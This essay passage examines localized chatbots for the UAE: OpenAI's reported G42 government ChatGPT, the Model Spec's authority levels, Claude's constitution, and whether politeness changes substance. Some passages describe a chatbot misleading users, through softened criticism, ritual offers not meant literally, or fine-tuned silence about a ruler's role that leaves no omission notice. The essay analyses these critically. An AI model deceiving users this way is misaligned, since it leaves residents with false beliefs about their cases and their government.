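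Under the rubric, judges must also ignore writing quality and give a 5, the top score, whenever a question is factual and unrelated to cultural or religious values. If a customer asked where his parcel was and the chatbot curtly replied, "Late. Check again on Thursday," the answer should still get a 5 for fit with Arab norms.

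## A ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

A government that wants a chatbot with local manners can build its own model or ask a foreign provider to adapt one, and the UAE is trying both. Albergotti (2026) reported in February, in the Semafor news story *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government.

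Albergotti's sources expected this version to speak the local dialect fluently and said it might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the national security adviser, so the company is unlikely to check the government. Residents would keep access to the global ChatGPT, which OpenAI planned to change only where Emirati law prohibits content.

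OpenAI would make the government version by fine-tuning an existing model. A person familiar with the technique told Albergotti that small adjustments can bring out a dialect by making better use of samples already in the training text. That is plausible, since DeepSeek V3 had learned far more taarof than its English responses showed. But fine-tuning can also change what a model says about a government without being asked, and neither change would appear in the system prompt.

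Nobody appears to have reported a launch since then, but the partnership has grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes four agreements signed on November 2. Under one, OpenAI and the G42 subsidiary Inception42 will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to the country's government, businesses and schools. Another covers a system that helps officials check permit and certificate applications against Abu Dhabi's rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. The system's models run in data centres inside the UAE.

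Essaid (2026) reports in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* that a senior Abu Dhabi official dates the partnership to early 2026. Albergotti's story appeared at about the same time, but it is unclear whether the permit system grew out of the ChatGPT project.

### What localization may change

OpenAI published its localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the same day as Albergotti's story. The policy's one named example is a pilot for students in Estonia that uses local curricula, and it doesn't name the UAE. OpenAI writes that localization may affect "language or tone" but not "the substance or balance of facts presented".

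That promise is narrower than it seems, because OpenAI applies some of its principles to every deployment and others only to products it offers directly to consumers.

| Principle | ChatGPT and other consumer products | Operators' and organizations' versions |
|---|---|---|
| No help with severe harms, such as persecution or mass surveillance | Required | Required |
| No use for manipulation or for eroding civic participation | Required | Required |
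| Protection of privacy | Required | Required |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Required | Encouraged |
| Localization changes tone but not facts | Required | Encouraged |
| Users learn about important changes, such as omitted content | Required | Encouraged |

The word "encouraged" comes from OpenAI's Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) explains that the last three principles may not make sense in every case, and that anyone can still get a transparent experience from ChatGPT itself. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared that edition with the October 2026 one and found the red-line principles unchanged.

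A version of ChatGPT for a government's own use looks more like an organization's subscription than a consumer product. If OpenAI classifies it that way, the promise about facts won't apply to a localized ChatGPT whose sponsor reportedly wants it to follow a political line.

For consumer ChatGPT too, OpenAI's Spec exempts legal compliance from its limit on localization. Emirati speech law is broad. A 2021 cybercrime law, for instance, makes it an offence to mock the state or its rulers online. When a law requires an omission, OpenAI promises to say in each affected answer what type of information was removed and why, without revealing the information itself. It also promises to identify anything added. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, someone who asked about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request violates local law.

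Users could collect these notices, which would give outsiders a rough idea of how often the law affects answers and on which subjects.

### The order of authority

The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI calls operators "developers". The examples below show how the ranking might work for Khalid's online shop.

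| Level | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | No help with violence |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds | Different rules for younger users |
| Developer | The shop | "Write in Gulf dialect and close with a blessing" |
| User | Khalid | "Please answer in English" |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | Don't swear |

Mowshowitz describes this order as "fundamentally unchanged" in the October 2026 edition, but notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on privacy and applicable law when it explains the purpose of the root level. If OpenAI counts a country's speech laws as applicable, those laws could take precedence over instructions from any operator or customer.

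OpenAI also places defaults at the lower levels. Objectivity is a user-level default, so an operator or a user can change it, but only with an explicit request. A guideline can also be overridden implicitly. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. A customer who types in Kuwaiti dialect gives a similar hint about how the shop should answer, although the shop's own instructions would still come first.

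In the October revision, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, so that style can adapt to what people prefer, and added a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This may remove some rules of taste that suit English better than Arabic. But the model now has to work out which norms are relevant, and the models in TaarofBench often failed to do so even when the prompt placed the scene in Iran.

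Operators can set the chatbot's tone almost however they like. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and operators can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The shop could require kinship terms, ban them, or require MSA. If Khalid asked for English and the shop allowed only Arabic, the chatbot should briefly say that it can't switch. The Spec has a similar example in which an operator allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles.

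An operator can also keep an instruction about tone secret. In another of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot that it can't authorize refunds and should use empathetic language when explaining this. The company marks both instructions as confidential but lets the chatbot share the first, so a customer who asks will learn that it can't give refunds but not that the company told it to sound empathetic. A Gulf operator could likewise tell a chatbot to say *haggak alayna* ("your right is upon us") and keep that instruction secret, even if the chatbot has no power to fix the customer's problem.

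The models don't always follow the Spec. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking in tests that cover tone as well as safety. Those averages don't show how well the models comply in Arabic.

### Operators and tone in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* also distinguishes the provider, the operator and the user. It asks Claude to generally trust them in that order, but to use judgment rather than a strict ranking. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a reasonable employer, and follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. For dialect, greetings and kinship terms, the result should be much the same as under OpenAI's Spec.

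The constitution also gives customers some protections that an operator can't remove. Claude should tell them what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, and should refuse to demean them in ways they would not want. The second protection depends on what the customer finds offensive.

Anthropic also rules out white lies, which many people consider good manners. The rule covers only sincere assertions, so a ritual phrase might be exempt if both sides recognize it as ritual. A Claude chatbot that told an Iranian customer "it's nothing, be our guest" would be relying on that exemption, which would not apply to a customer who had never heard of taarof.

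Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. For a government version, it may matter more which models each company's document covers. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. OpenAI's red lines apply to every deployment, but they don't cover tone or balance.

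### Tone against substance

Even in English, people disagree about which instructions concern only tone. OpenAI's October revision retired style guidance, including instructions to "love humanity" and "be curious." Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

One way to test OpenAI's line is to imagine two customers in different countries, each reading the version written for them. If both end up with the same beliefs about their case and the same options, localization has changed only the tone. A greeting easily passes this test, because neither *hayyak Allah* nor "Hi Khalid" tells Khalid anything about his parcel.

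A ritual refusal is harder to handle. Suppose a ministry's chatbot offers an elderly man a home visit to renew his identity card, and he replies, "No, I don't want to trouble you." If the model treats this as a ritual refusal and offers again, he may accept. In that case, following local manners affects whether an official comes to his house, not just how the chatbot words its replies.

OpenAI could answer that the substance is what the man wants, and that knowing his culture only helps the model find out. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October edition, supports this by saying that the company wants models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". But the new Spec also warns the model not to treat its prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision already made. Booking the visit without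 asking would therefore go too far, but offering once more satisfies both demands. If the man's refusal was ritual, the second offer is good manners, and if it was sincere, he only has to say no again.

Having a chatbot make offers that aren't meant literally is harder to defend. Most UAE residents are foreigners, so a reader who is told "don't worry about the fee" may not know that the fee is still due.

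Softened criticism can also mislead, even when every word is accurate. Suppose Maryam applies for a permit to import food, and the chatbot tells her that her application "could be stronger". What she learns depends on how officials use the phrase. If a share *p* of applications fail, and officials use the phrase for a share *a* of those that fail and a share *b* of those that pass, then

chance of failure, given the phrase = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

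Say that 30% of applications fail, and that local officials use the phrase for 90% of the failing ones and 10% of the others. A reader who knows this should put the chance of failure at

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79%

Now suppose that Maryam comes from a place where officials say it about only 10% of failing applications and 50% of passing ones, because they describe real problems bluntly. She would infer

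0.03 / (0.03 + 0.35) ≈ 8%

These figures are invented, but they show why a tester couldn't check OpenAI's promise just by comparing two texts and would have to ask readers what they concluded. An operator can reduce the risk by stating the decisive fact outright ("the authority can't approve this without a health certificate") and adding polite phrases before and after it.

A chatbot that stays silent about a ruler's part in a problem fails the test outright. If a resident asks why a housing programme is late and the answer leaves out a ruler's decision to cut its budget, the resident comes away with a false idea of the cause. The chatbot could mention the cut courteously by using the ruler's full title and giving the official reason for the decision. Courtesy therefore doesn't justify the omission, even if public criticism threatens the ruler's face and many citizens would find it disrespectful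 from the state's own chatbot.

OpenAI's notices might not cover this kind of silence, because they apply to omissions that a law requires, not ones that a sponsor merely prefers. Fine-tuning could also prevent a notice from appearing. A filter that removes a passage can attach a notice, but a model fine-tuned not to mention a subject never writes the passage, so nothing triggers one. To detect the gap, someone would have to ask the global and local versions the same questions in the same variety of Arabic, then list the facts missing from the local answers. Outsiders could do that only if the government gave them access.

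### Who should decide

Providers have a strong claim to set the minimum standard. People can cite a published rule that applies in every country when they object to a rude operator or a censorious government, and only the provider can build that rule into the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes an ideal of AI that more people can "help shape".

However, nobody in Abu Dhabi or Baghdad elected OpenAI, and the company isn't independent of the governments it deals with. MGX, an Emirati investment vehicle backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking another $50 billion when news of the ChatGPT project broke. A provider can reply that a public rulebook at least lets outsiders see and dispute the rules, and OpenAI has asked people where they disagree with the new one.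 But its critics will find little to measure it against. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that hardly any independent guidance exists for writing such documents.

The case for giving governments some say over imported models is that few countries can build a leading one themselves. Without that say, they would have to accept a foreign company's idea of courtesy in their own schools and ministries. OpenAI says governments consistently ask for "sovereign AI they can build with us". A government is also responsible for how its offices treat the public, so it can reasonably decide how their chatbots address people.

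But a government also has an interest in what a chatbot leaves out. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the programme behind its Emirati partnership as "rooted in democratic values", which is hard to reconcile with a hereditary monarchy's political line. Anyone who dislikes the government version can use the global one for general questions, but that doesn't help with public services, because a trader who needs an Abu Dhabi import permit can't apply to a different government.

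Operators usually know their customers better than a provider or a ministry does, and they lose business when they offend customers. OpenAI relies on this when it grants operators "broad latitude", on the theory that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive in an open market. The theory works for a shoe shop with rivals but badly for the only water company in town, and even a competitive market may reward pleasant wording that hides poor service. Human agents follow scripts too, but a customer can often ask them for a supervisor. An operator that wants control over a chatbot's tone should therefore at least let customers find out what the chatbot can't do and reach a person who can do it.

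The customer has the best claim of the four to set the tone. Only Maryam knows whether "my sister" pleases her, and no national setting could suit both an Emirati pensioner and an Indian engineer who use the same bank. In practice, though, most people never open a settings menu, and customers can't ask for facts they don't know are missing. A customer might also choose a chatbot that never criticizes anything, then submit a bad application.

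The model can solve part of this by adapting to the way a customer writes, within a useful limit set by the Spec. It can change its style on a hint, but should adopt a particular perspective only when explicitly asked. Newsroom America reports that the model should not infer a perspective from what it thinks people want to hear. A chatbot could therefore reply to Maryam in her Kuwaiti dialect and return her blessing, without guessing from that dialect what she would like to hear about the emir.
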